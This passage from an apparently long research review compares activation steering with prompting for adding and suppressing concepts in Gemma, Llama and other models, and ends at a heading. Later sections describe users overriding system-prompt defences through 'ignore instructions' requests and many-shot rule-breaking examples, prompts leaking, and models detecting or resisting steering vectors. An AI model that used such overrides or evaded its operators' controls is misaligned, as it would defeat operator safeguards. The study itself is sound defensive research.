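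More seriously, the belief account does not predict broken language. A model certain that the topic was the Golden Gate Bridge should write fluently about the bridge and ignore the herbs. This matches the milder stage of overdosing, where the concept takes over, but not strings of repeated words, which more likely occur because steering has pushed the activations far from natural ones.

### What steering damages

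*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) helps to separate the two kinds of damage. It tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with the vectors acting at layer 20. Two of the methods were forms of prompting. One used a prompt that a language model had written for each concept, as in AxBench. The other used a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even if it made no sense.

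The table shows results on the 9B model for English requests and 50 concepts about ordinary text. Each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. PSR is Heyman and Vandeputte's method with a varying dose.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Gain in steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
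| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| PSR, every layer | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| PSR, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| SAE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The RePS vector introduced the concept more strongly than the written prompt did, but it scored lower because its answers strayed from the question. Unnatural activations probably don't cause most of that loss, because the fixed prompt, which can only produce reachable states, lost 0.51 for relevance while introducing the concept about as strongly. Pushing a concept hard by any method seems to reduce relevance, as the belief account would suggest. PSR at every layer is a partial exception, since it introduced the concept nearly as strongly as the fixed prompt with less than half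 the loss.

Fluency shows a different pattern. Neither prompt lost more than 0.04 in fluency, while every steering method in the table lost at least 0.10, as one would expect if unfamiliar activations damage the language itself. But at the best-scoring steering factors, lost fluency is the smaller part of the damage for the stronger vectors.

Yang and colleagues chose one factor per method for all concepts, whereas AxBench chose one per concept, so their table somewhat understates how well vectors perform. They also chose the factor on the same instructions they used for testing, which slightly inflates the results of every method that has one.

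AxBench measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues added nine more measures, covering exam questions, language understanding, maths, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. For each measure, they divided the amount it worsened by its range, so a fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 counts as 0.2/2 = 0.10. The composite side effect is the average over all eleven measures. PSR at every layer raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model. The composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, meaning that the measures worsened by an average of 11 and 12 per cent of their range.

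For methods with an adjustable factor, the combined side effects generally worsened as the concept rating rose. On both models, no activation-steering method introduced the concept more strongly than the written prompt without also causing worse side effects. This result depended little on weighting all eleven side-effect measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8 per cent of them no method beat the written prompt on both concept and side effects. When the draws put nearly all the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89 per cent on the 2B model and 92 per cent on the 9B model.

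This result shows only that no steering method beats the prompt on both counts at once, not that the prompt beats every method. A user who needs the concept in nearly every response might accept the extra damage from PSR, and a written prompt has no factor to increase. The composite also hides differences between the measures. For instance, methods that did well on refusing harmless requests often did badly on other measures.

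Some of the damage depends on the concept's direction as well as the steering strength. Certain vectors slightly improved the 2B model's exam results at low strength. When Yang and colleagues reversed these vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses, which should not have happened if any small disturbance had the same effect. They suggest that the concept's direction overlaps with directions the model uses for other tasks.

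Loss of relevance grew when Yang and colleagues translated the requests into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish while keeping each method's factor the same. On the 9B model, the RePS vector's concept gain barely fell, from 1.39 to 1.34, but its loss of relevance grew from 0.66 to 0.89. The loss grew from 0.38 to 0.67 for difference in means, and only from 0.04 to 0.08 for the written prompt. A factor that suits English may be too strong in other languages. But the fixed prompt's loss also grew, from 0.51 to 0.70, so steering can't be the whole reason.

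### Concept directions built in during training

Some of this damage might come from poorly estimated directions, which a different kind of model could avoid. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built concept directions into Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from Guide Labs with eight billion weights. It generates text by filling in masked tokens a block at a time.

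Just before the output, a "concept module" rebuilds each activation as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of learned directions for about 33,000 labelled concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The labels came from an automatic system that annotated more than a trillion tokens of training text. Because the final step from h̄ to the output token scores is linear, each concept's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly.

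To steer towards a concept, a program adds the concept's direction to the activations of masked tokens, from a chosen layer upwards. Nobody has to estimate the direction afterwards, because the model already uses it to make predictions. Madsen and colleagues also replace the usual search for a factor with a formula. With e for the direction at length 1 and W_y for the output weights of token y, the strength is

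γ = τ / max(e · W_y)

where the maximum is over all tokens and τ is the same for every concept. If one unit of a "publishing" direction raises its most favoured token's score by 0.5 and one unit of a "biochemistry" direction raises its own by 0.1, then τ = 10 gives strengths of 20 and 100. Each push would raise the score of its favourite token by 10.

This makes doses comparable between concepts, but it does not keep the activations natural. Training combines the concept directions only in the module after the last layer, while steering also adds them in earlier layers, where the model may not have learned to use them. The formula also accounts only for the added vector's direct effect on the output, not for what those layers do with it or for the request the model is answering.

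Most of the evidence for the design concerns benchmark performance and interpretability. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Four measures of interpretability, including how well the model detects labelled concepts and how much of each prediction passes through the concept module, improved as models grew. None of the four compares steered responses with prompted ones, so these improvements are not evidence that built-in directions narrow the gap between steering and prompting.

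## Whether the gap narrows as models grow

In AxBench, prompting's average score rose by half from the 2B to the 9B model, while the scores for difference in means and SAEs barely changed. If that pattern held at every size, steering would fall further behind with each larger model. Later steering vectors do score higher on larger models, so whether steering falls further behind depends on whether they improve as fast as prompting does.

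### Models trained to obey text

A common explanation for prompting's lead is that developers train models to follow written instructions. In his July 2025 post for Stanford NLP, Wu writes that models are "heavily post-trained to follow given instructions", and that prompting has therefore become the default way to control them. Post-training is all the training after a model learns to predict the next token, including instruction tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison with prompting can seem unfair for this reason, though they accept that prompting's lead matters for most practical uses.

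If larger models also follow instructions better, a prompt such as "always mention the Golden Gate Bridge" will work better on each new model without being changed. Steering benefits less, because each model needs its own vector and developers do not train their models to respond to steering vectors.

Some evidence fits this account. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests, Gemma-2-2B followed a formatting instruction in the prompt 67 per cent of the time and Gemma-2-9B 86 per cent. Wu and colleagues found that larger models were also more likely to obey a user who told them to ignore the system prompt, which is a drawback of the same ability. But size is not the only influence. Mistral-7B followed the formatting instructions 62 per cent of the time, less often than the smaller Gemma-2-2B. In the Google DeepMind work on Gemini that Kurzeja co-wrote, prompting became much stronger between two versions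 of the same model.

The explanation also makes a prediction that researchers can check. Instruction tuning should help prompting more than it helps steering.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning also helps steering. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests function vectors, which researchers compute from a model's activations while it performs a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the vector to the model's activations makes it perform the task on a new input. Across 12 tasks, steering was more accurate in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, by an average of 0.21 for Llama, 0.09 for Gemma and 0.07 for Mistral. Accuracy was higher in 34 of the 36 combinations of task and model family.

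*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) offers similar evidence for vectors that change which tool a model calls. At the last layer used for steering, vectors from tuned models were 1.5 to 1.9 times as closely aligned with the target token's output direction as those from base models. Steering was ineffective in a 270-million-parameter base model.

A third experiment, in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), gives a better idea of what tuning adds. It computes function vectors from written instructions instead of worked examples. The developers of OLMo-2-7B released a copy of the model after each stage of tuning. Vectors from the copies trained on example responses and on preferences worked better than those from the base model, and the final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. With vectors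 moved from the corresponding tuned models, three base models came close to the tuned models' accuracy.

So those base models could already do much of the task once the right vector was present, but they seem to have lacked the ability to produce that vector from an instruction. This supports the claim that tuning favours prompting, because prompting depends on that ability and steering with a vector does not. The support is indirect, though, since performing a task correctly is very different from working a bridge into advice about herbs.

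A direct test would use the same judge to score a prompt and a vector on a base model and its tuned version. Wu and colleagues used tuned models for both comparisons. The test would be awkward to run, because a base model may not answer the herb question, and both methods would then lose marks for relevance.

### Four sizes of Gemma

The RePS experiments cover the widest range of model sizes tested on AxBench's concepts, from 2 billion to 27 billion weights. The table compares prompting with the rank-1 RePS vector, and its last column shows how far RePS beat a vector trained by language modelling.

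| Model and layer | Prompting | RePS vector | Gap | Vector as share of prompting | RePS's lead over language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | −0.058 | 108% | 0.093 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.125 | 83% | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.183 | 83% | 0.104 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 | 0.448 | 58% | 0.044 |
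| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.256 | 83% | 0.011 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.278 | 82% | 0.041 |

Prompting and steering both improve with model size, but the gap between their scores is wider at 27B than at either layer of the 2B model. Steering seems to keep pace in relative terms, with the vector reaching 82 or 83 per cent of prompting's score in four of the six settings.

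Prompting's advantage grows with model size when measured by how far each method falls short of the maximum score of 2. The vector's shortfall is 1.1 times prompting's at layer 20 of the 2B model, 1.2 times at layer 20 of the 9B model, 1.5 times at 12B and 1.6 times at 27B. If every response scored either 0 or 2, prompting would fail on 63 per cent of responses at layer 20 of the 2B model and the vector on 70 per cent. At 27B, the figures would be 23 and 37 per cent.

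The steady 83 per cent is also less regular than it seems, because the share depends on the layer. Wu and colleagues found that steerability varied drastically between layers of the Gemma-3 models. They chose those layers by a search, whereas the Gemma-2 layers came with AxBench's concept lists. If we count only the better layer for each model, the vector's share is 108 per cent at 2B, then 83, 83 and 82. On this view, steering lost its lead between 2B and 9B, and its share barely changes in the larger models.

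On the Gemma-3 models, RePS's advantage over language modelling shrank to less than the variation between repeated runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that a larger search over training settings raised every method's score. The language-modelling vector alone reaches 82 per cent of prompting's score at 12B and 79 per cent at 27B, so the preference objective contributes little to steering's performance on the larger models.

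### What else changed between the families

The 12B model has only a third more weights than the 9B model, but prompting scored 0.41 higher on it and the vector 0.34 higher than at layer 20 of the 9B model. Going from 12B to 27B more than doubles the weights, and it added only 0.06 and 0.04. The large jump therefore probably has more to do with the change of model family and of test than with size. Wu and colleagues changed several things when they moved to Gemma-3:

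- **Concepts.** Each Gemma-2 column averages 500 concepts. The Gemma-3 columns use 100, drawn from the list for layer 20 of the 9B model.
- **Training data.** The instructions in the Gemma-3 training examples no longer depend on the concept's genre (text, code or maths). This should help the vectors and makes no difference to prompting, which needs no training.
- **Output length.** The limit rose from 128 tokens to 768, the length at which prompting scored best on average.
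- **Tuning.** Each combination of method and objective got 168 training runs instead of 72.
- **Steering factors.** Training used factors from 20 to 200 instead of 2 to 20, and testing went up to 400 instead of 50.

The new data and the extra tuning favour the vector, and the output length favours prompting. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

Comparisons within a family avoid most of this. Gemma-3 12B and 27B share the same concepts, data, output length and tuning budget, and the gap between prompting and the vector grew by only 0.02 from the smaller model to the larger, too little to distinguish from chance. Gemma-2 2B and 9B have different concept lists but otherwise the same set-up, and the gap grew by 0.24 at the earlier layers and 0.32 at the later ones.

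A clean test of scale would compare models of several sizes from one family, using the same concepts, example responses, output length and judge for all of them. It would search layers at matching depths and use the same number of runs for each model. It would also include some effort to improve the prompts, which neither of Wu and colleagues' comparisons did.

However, using the same learning rates for every model would not be fair. Bao and colleagues calculated that the learning rate for a steering vector's direction should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of entries in an activation, and the rate for its steering factor should grow in proportion to √n. If n rises from 2,000 to 8,000, the first rate should halve and the second should double. Wu and colleagues tried the same two learning rates, 0.04 and 0.08, at every size. Bao and colleagues' calculation assumes that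 only n grows while the number of layers stays fixed, which is not how developers build larger models, so its results are only a starting point for a search for the best learning rates.

Such tests are rare partly because they require a lot of computing. *HyperSteer* (2025) tested only Gemma-2-2B for this reason, and proposes training at other model sizes to show that the method holds up when larger models make better use of their input. Heyman and Vandeputte later listed a HyperSteer score on Gemma-2-9B that was level with prompting's, so the method has held up at one larger size.

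### Other families

Bao and colleagues' best trained vector scored 84 per cent as high as prompting on Gemma-2-9B and 104 per cent as high on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. This is partly because AxBench's prompts scored only 1.060 on Qwen, slightly less than on a Gemma model with under a third of the weights, even though prompting improved with each increase in size within the Gemma family. By contrast, Braun and colleagues' summarisation tests, which went up to Llama 70B, favoured prompting as models grew.

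The differences between families also appear in *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), which steers seven instruction-tuned models towards explaining things by analogy. An explicit prompt was the strongest method, with combined scores of about 3.8 to 4.6 on 300 test requests. Adding a vector to a neutral prompt raised the combined score by 0.53 to 0.80 on the Gemma-2 models, where steering worked best at a strength of 1 and collapsed beyond that. On Llama-3.1 the gain was 0.15. On Qwen-2.5 the score was still rising at a strength of 2, the highest tested. The paper relates these differences to whether developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, as for Gemma-2, or mixed it in, as for Qwen-2.5. Three families are too few to separate the effect of pretraining data from their other differences.

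Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reported that larger models are harder to steer. They applied contrastive activation addition to the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, using two-choice questions about refusing harmful requests. They fitted a curve to the largest effect on each model, where x is the number of weights in billions:

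y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

This gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B. The curve has three constants and is fitted to three points, so the close fit is little evidence that the decline follows this shape.

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. A simpler possibility is that the vectors were too weak. They added each vector to one layer at a time, scaled it to the average length of the activation differences it came from, and did not search for a better strength. Wu and colleagues used steering factors ten times as large on Gemma-3 as on Gemma-2. Ali and colleagues propose testing stronger vectors and steering several layers next. Their result shows that the same steering method has less effect on larger Llama 2 models, but they tested only one behaviour and did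 not compare steering with prompting, so it does not show how the gap between the two changes with size.

### Models that recover from steering

Larger models may also correct themselves while being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them with SAE features unrelated to the question. They set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. A judge looked for responses in which the model openly started again, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and gave a better answer.

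Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B stopped and restarted its answer in 3.8 per cent of responses. Llama-3.1-8B and the Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters did so in under 1 per cent. In one response, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a much better explanation with a stray reference to the physics of light. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials.

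The model doesn't need to detect the steering vector to restart its answer, because reading its own off-topic text can be enough. McKenzie and colleagues copied the opening of steered responses into a fresh run without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. In the matched steered runs, the model restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. The vector therefore made recovery harder.

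It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. McKenzie and colleagues let the steered model continue from three starting points and scored the relevance of each continuation. The score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matched length, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest may occur because the model's wording of the correction provides better context than an ordinary passage, or because making the correction activates something inside the model that counters the steering vector.

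These results suggest another way that training models to obey text could work against steering. A response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge fits the input if the system prompt includes a request for it, but not if a vector brings in the bridge and the input contains only the question about herbs. A model that follows its input closely may then return to herbs. Telling the model to stop and return to the question whenever it noticed itself drifting raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent on Llama-3.3-70B. The effect was smaller on smaller models.

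Models openly correct themselves too rarely to explain the gap, though. If 3.8 per cent of responses dropped from a perfect score to 0, the average steering score would fall by 0.076, about a quarter of the gap on Gemma-3-27B. The real effect would probably be smaller, because McKenzie and colleagues used steering strengths that ruined the first attempt, while AxBench selects strengths that keep responses relevant. But McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit corrections, so their figures miss cases where a model drifted back to the question without saying so. They also say they can't tell whether size, architecture or training sets Llama-3.3-70B apart, and Gemma-2-27B behaved like the small models.

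A model's ability to notice a steering vector is separate from its ability to resist one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that open models report an injected vector at moderate rates and never report one that isn't there. The detection circuit is absent from base models, so it seems to be a product of post-training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studies detection mainly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and incidentally confirms that a simple vector for "cat" still makes a model of that size start talking about cats. For *Steering Awareness* (2025), researchers trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect steering, and the best detected 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts it had not seen. But the trained models became easier to steer on a set of factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

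### The argument that steering will stop working

A widely discussed worry is that these abilities will grow until steering fails. The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that a usable steering strength has to lie between two limits. Below the lower limit the model recovers from the steering, and above the upper limit it loses its capabilities. If the limits converge as models improve, eventually no usable strength will remain.

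One test of this asked the Gemma 3 models "What type of bird is a caracara?", to which the correct answer is a falcon. A vector made from the difference between "owl" and "hawk" steered the models towards answering "owl", and five simple Python problems measured how much the steering harmed their coding. The smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left their coding largely intact, while the larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Questions about the capital of Australia and about a planet gave a similar pattern on the three smallest models.

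This is a real effect of size within one family, but it is weak evidence about introducing concepts. To answer "owl", a model has to override a fact it knows, and the author suspects that larger models store such facts more redundantly. Introducing a concept, such as mentioning a bridge in advice about herbs, doesn't require overriding a fact. The vector also came from a single pair of words, without training. Wu and colleagues' trained vectors scored 1.230 at 12B and 1.269 at 27B on the same family, so some steering strength must have given responses that were both on topic and fluent.

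Several replies to the post make similar points about its method. One commenter recommends steering at more layers and testing more questions, and had also tried a different method, which learns changes in a space derived from the model's weights. On Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion weights, the commenter saw no clear limit as the models grew. The author accepts that better methods may keep working, but notes that researchers would then have to find a better one for each new generation of models. AxBench's scores give that concern some support, since difference in means did no better on the 9B model than on the 2B model, and only vectors that researchers had trained and tuned more carefully improved with size.

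## Suppressing a concept

Prompting also beats steering at keeping a concept out of a response, but less consistently. When a request invited a topic, an instruction forbidding that topic worked better than a steering vector on all four Gemma models that Wu and colleagues tested. For rules about format, the vector worked better on the two larger models. When users tried to override the instruction, the instruction lost much of its effect on the larger models, while the vector kept at least three quarters of its score.

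### The task and its score

Suppose a tour company doesn't want its assistant to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and a user asks for a day out in San Francisco that includes it. A good response plans the day without the bridge. Wu and colleagues created requests like this by having a language model rewrite AlpacaEval instructions to ask for the concept being suppressed. They then compared two defences. The first put a system prompt before the request. GPT-4o-mini wrote this prompt, which told the model to avoid the concept even if it then couldn't answer the question directly. The second used the vectors they had trained to introduce each concept, but with negative steering factors.

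The score reverses AxBench's concept rating and leaves the other two as they were. With c for concept, i for instruction and f for fluency,

suppression score = 3 / (1/(2 − c) + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent plan that never mentions the bridge has ratings of 0, 2 and 2, and scores 2. A passing mention raises c to 1 and lowers the score to 1.5. A plan built around the bridge scores 0. A string of random words also scores 0, because its fluency rating is 0.

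A score of 2 may be impossible on some requests. If the judge deducts a point because the response omits something the user asked for, the ratings become 0, 1 and 2 and the score is 1.5. The main results also include no score for an undefended model, so they show which defence is better but not how much either one improves on having no defence.

### Subtracting a direction and projecting it out

A negative steering factor subtracts the same amount, βw, from every activation, where w has length 1 and β is the size of the push. Projection removes only the part of the activation that lies along w:

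h → h − (h · w) w

*MidSteer* (2026) calls this concept erasure and notes that doubling the amount removed gives a reflection, so a reading of 5 becomes −5. The removal term in RePS applies the projection only when the reading is positive.

The table shows all four applied to the two-number example, where w = (0.6, 0.8). The first two tokens are the bridge and herb tokens from before, and the third is a comma with a slightly negative reading. Each cell gives the new activation, then its reading along w.

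| Token | Before | Subtract, β = 5 | Project | Project if positive | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (5, 7), 8.6 | (2, 3), 3.6 | (−0.16, 0.12), 0 | (−0.16, 0.12), 0 | (−5.32, −6.76), −8.6 |
| Herb | (2, 1), 2.0 | (−1, −3), −3.0 | (0.8, −0.6), 0 | (0.8, −0.6), 0 | (−0.4, −2.2), −2.0 |
| Comma | (1, −2), −1.0 | (−2, −6), −6.0 | (1.6, −1.2), 0 | (1, −2), −1.0 | (2.2, −0.4), 1.0 |

Subtraction again changes the bridge token too little and the other tokens too much. Projection removes each token's exact component along the concept direction, but this moves the comma towards the concept, from −1.0 to 0, and reflection moves it further. The conditional version leaves the comma unchanged. Unlike subtraction, projection has no strength that can be increased to compensate if the model also represents the bridge along a second direction.

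Wu and colleagues suppressed concepts by subtracting vectors at test time and reported no test scores for projection. They also reused the factors for introducing concepts, with the sign reversed, so the weakest steering available on the Gemma-3 models used a factor of −20. The same vectors may therefore be able to suppress concepts better than they did in the published tests.

The training examples also differ from the test because RePS's removal term uses ordinary instructions, which don't invite the concept, while every test request does. Wu and colleagues tried adding pairs in which the request asks for the concept and the preferred response lacks it, but dropped them after comparing performance on their small development set. They chose their training settings by the steering score, which measures introduction. If they judged these pairs by the same score, they could have discarded a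 change that helped only suppression.

Subtraction can also make unrelated words more likely. In Steerling-8B, which has built-in concept directions, each direction raises the scores of some output tokens and lowers those of others. Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Suppose one unit of that direction adds 0.5 to the score of "journal" and −0.4 to the score of "problem". Subtracting 20 units lowers "journal" by 10 but raises "problem" by 8, making "problem" about 3,000 times as likely relative to a token that the direction doesn't affect.

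Their remedy changes only the tokens that the direction favours. With a for the amount that one unit of the direction adds to a token's score, and s for the strength,

score → score − s · max(0, a)

"Journal" still drops by 10 and "problem" stays where it was. Madsen and colleagues combine this with ordinary subtraction in the layers below. The steering scores they give for Steerling-8B measure how well it introduces concepts, so they don't show how well the combination suppresses them.

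### Suppressing AxBench's concepts

The table gives the suppression scores from the main test. The last two columns show how far prompting outscored the RePS vectors at suppressing concepts and how far it outscored the same vectors at introducing them.

| Model and layer | Prompting | Vector, language modelling | Vector, RePS | Prompting's lead, suppressing | Prompting's lead, introducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
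| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 | 0.192 | −0.058 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.467 | 0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 | 0.347 | 0.183 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 | 0.597 | 0.448 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 | 0.262 | 0.256 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 | 0.227 | 0.278 |

Prompting was better than steering at suppressing concepts in all six settings. On the Gemma-2 models, its lead was 0.15 to 0.34 wider for suppression than for introduction. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the steering vector beat prompting at introducing a concept but was clearly worse at suppressing it. On the Gemma-3 models, prompting's lead was about the same for both tasks. In Llama 2 Chat, adding a vector also usually changed behaviour more than subtracting it.

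The training objective mattered only on Gemma-3. On Gemma-2, the language-modelling vectors scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the RePS vectors, although they weren't trained to remove concepts. On Gemma-3, RePS led by 0.12 at 12B and 0.09 at 27B, more than the 0.05 by which repeated runs could differ. Its lead at introducing concepts on those two models was only 0.01 and 0.04, so its removal term may explain its lead at suppression. This is a guess, since Wu and colleagues don't report suppression scores for RePS without that term.

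Prompting's suppression score fell from about 1.44 on Gemma-2-9B to 1.26 on Gemma-3-27B, even though its score for introducing concepts rose by nearly half. The drop doesn't show that larger models are worse at avoiding a topic, because the Gemma-3 models could write longer responses, which have more chances to mention the concept. Wu and colleagues chose the longer limit to suit introducing concepts, and the best length for suppressing them may be shorter.

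These comparisons cover only rank-1 vectors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated LoRA and LoReFT for suppression, so it is unknown whether using more directions would help.

### Rules that a program can check

The result changes when the concept is a rule about format. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 such rules, including "use only capital letters", "respond only in Spanish" and "include at least 4 hashtags". The user's request asks for the format, and the defence has to prevent it. A short program rates how far the response follows the rule, while a language model still rates relevance and fluency. This time they tested the system prompt both before and after the user's request. For each Gemma-2 model, the table shows the vectors' results at the better of the two layers, which was always the earlier one.

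| Model | Prompt before request | Prompt after request | Vector, language modelling | Vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.843 | 1.034 | 1.083 | 1.039 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.924 | 1.220 | 1.198 | 1.124 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.769 | 0.815 | 1.041 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.969 | 0.960 |

The steering vectors beat the prompt placed before the request on every model. Against the prompt placed after the request, they roughly tied on the 2B model, lost on the 9B model and won on the two Gemma-3 models. The RePS vector's largest win was 0.29, on the 12B model.

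The reversal comes from a drop in prompting's scores, which on the Gemma-3 models were 0.44 to 0.53 lower on formats than on AxBench's concepts. The RePS vector scored about the same on both tests, within 0.07 at 12B and 27B. The comparison is rough because a program rates one set of concepts and a language model rates the other. It still suggests that the system prompt is unusually weak at suppressing formats, rather than that the vector is unusually good at it.

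Moving the prompt to the end helped on all four models, by 0.04 to 0.30. Wu and colleagues used only the earlier position in the main test, so prompting's lead on AxBench's concepts might have been larger if they had put the prompt last.

In one published sample, a user asked, in capitals, for instructions on wrapping a present, written only in capital letters. With the vector subtracted at layer 22, Gemma-3-12B opened by announcing a guide "using all capital letters" and then gave nine clear, complete steps in ordinary mixed case. Subtracting the vector changed the format, but the model still described its answer as the user had requested.

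### Rules that steering suppresses badly

On Gemma-3-12B, the vector worked well on rules such as replying in a particular language, using emojis and using exclamation marks. It did worse on double line breaks between paragraphs, the passive voice and the past tense. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first group is further from what the model writes by default. The training pairs support this explanation, because if the ordinary answer and the example answer both have double line breaks, the difference between them contains no information about line breaks.

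Another possible explanation is the way the checking programs score violations. For the three badly suppressed rules, a single instance earns the full concept rating of 2, which makes the suppression score 0. The programs for emojis and exclamation marks are more lenient. One exclamation mark gives a rating of 0.5, so an otherwise perfect response still scores 1.8, whereas one passive verb would reduce its score to 0.

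Most multi-paragraph explanations contain a double line break and at least one verb in the past tense or the passive, so they would score 0 even if the user had never asked for the format. To pass, the defence has to remove a normal feature of English prose, which is much harder than keeping the model from writing in Chinese. Running the checkers on ordinary answers to the original instructions would show how much of the failure is due to this.

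### When the user tries to override the defence

Wu and colleagues then tested requests that try to override the defence, either by telling the model to ignore instructions against the forbidden format or by first showing it many answers that break the rule. For the first kind, they used the same 20 rules and chose the vectors' factors from the test without override attempts. The table shows results for the vectors at the earlier layer of each Gemma-2 model.

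| Model | Prompt before request | Vector, language modelling | Vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.774 | 0.750 | 0.808 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.561 | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.728 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.700 | 0.734 |

On the 27B model, the override attempts reduced the prompt's score by 64 per cent and the RePS vector's by 24 per cent. Putting the prompt after the request had helped when users were not trying to override it, but became a disadvantage when they were, scoring only 0.171 at 12B and 0.135 at 27B.

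Wu and colleagues conclude that steering was more robust on all four models, but the result depends on the layer. At the later layers of the Gemma-2 models, the RePS vector scored 0.557 on the 2B model and 0.518 on the 9B model, both below the prompt. On the larger models, the vector beat the prompt but still scored low. A score of 0.734 is what a defence would get if 37 per cent of its responses were perfect and the rest scored 0. The prompt's 0.275 is equivalent to 14 per cent.

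### Why better instruction-following weakens a text defence

A user's attempt to override a system prompt is also an instruction, so training a model to follow instructions more reliably strengthens both the system prompt and the attempt to override it. Wu and colleagues give this as the reason such attempts worked better on larger models.

The scores fit this account within each family of models. From 2B to 9B, the score for the prompt placed before the request rose from 0.843 to 0.924 when nobody tried to override it, but fell from 0.774 to 0.561 when somebody did. From 12B to 27B, the score stayed at about 0.77 without an override attempt and fell from 0.427 to 0.275 with one. The larger models were no worse at following the system prompt in general, but it was easier to get them to disregard it.

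A vector avoids this problem, but it still has to outweigh the request. A model that responds more strongly to the request may therefore need stronger steering. This could partly explain why the RePS vector's score also fell between the 12B and 27B models, from 0.870 to 0.734.

The tests favour the vector in one respect, because the override attempts were all designed to defeat instructions rather than vectors. The results also cover only one family of models, with the system prompt simply placed before or after the request. A model trained to rank an operator's instructions above a user's might resist the override attempts better.

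In the second kind of attempt, Wu and colleagues put up to 200 rule-breaking answers before the request on Gemma-3-12B. They steered only the last 100 tokens of this long context, along with the response. As the number of examples grew, the vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the request and about as well as one placed after it. Adding more examples did not further harm the steered model's relevance or fluency.

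The model also tended to reveal the prompt when it was placed after the request. One response from Gemma-3-27B began by acknowledging the rule against capitals and promising to follow it. This is a problem for an operator who wants to keep the instruction secret. A steering vector can't leak this way because the input contains no text describing it.

In his July 2025 blog post, Zhengxuan Wu suggests that steering can be a safer and more robust alternative to prompting when suppression must be dependable. The evidence supports this for formats that users try to restore, but not yet for topics. The override tests used only the 20 rules, and prompting was better on every model for AxBench's concepts, where users asked for the topic but did not argue with the system prompt. A company that wants to keep a rival's name out of its responses therefore has no direct evidence about which method would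 work better against a determined user.

### The reverse test, and its cost

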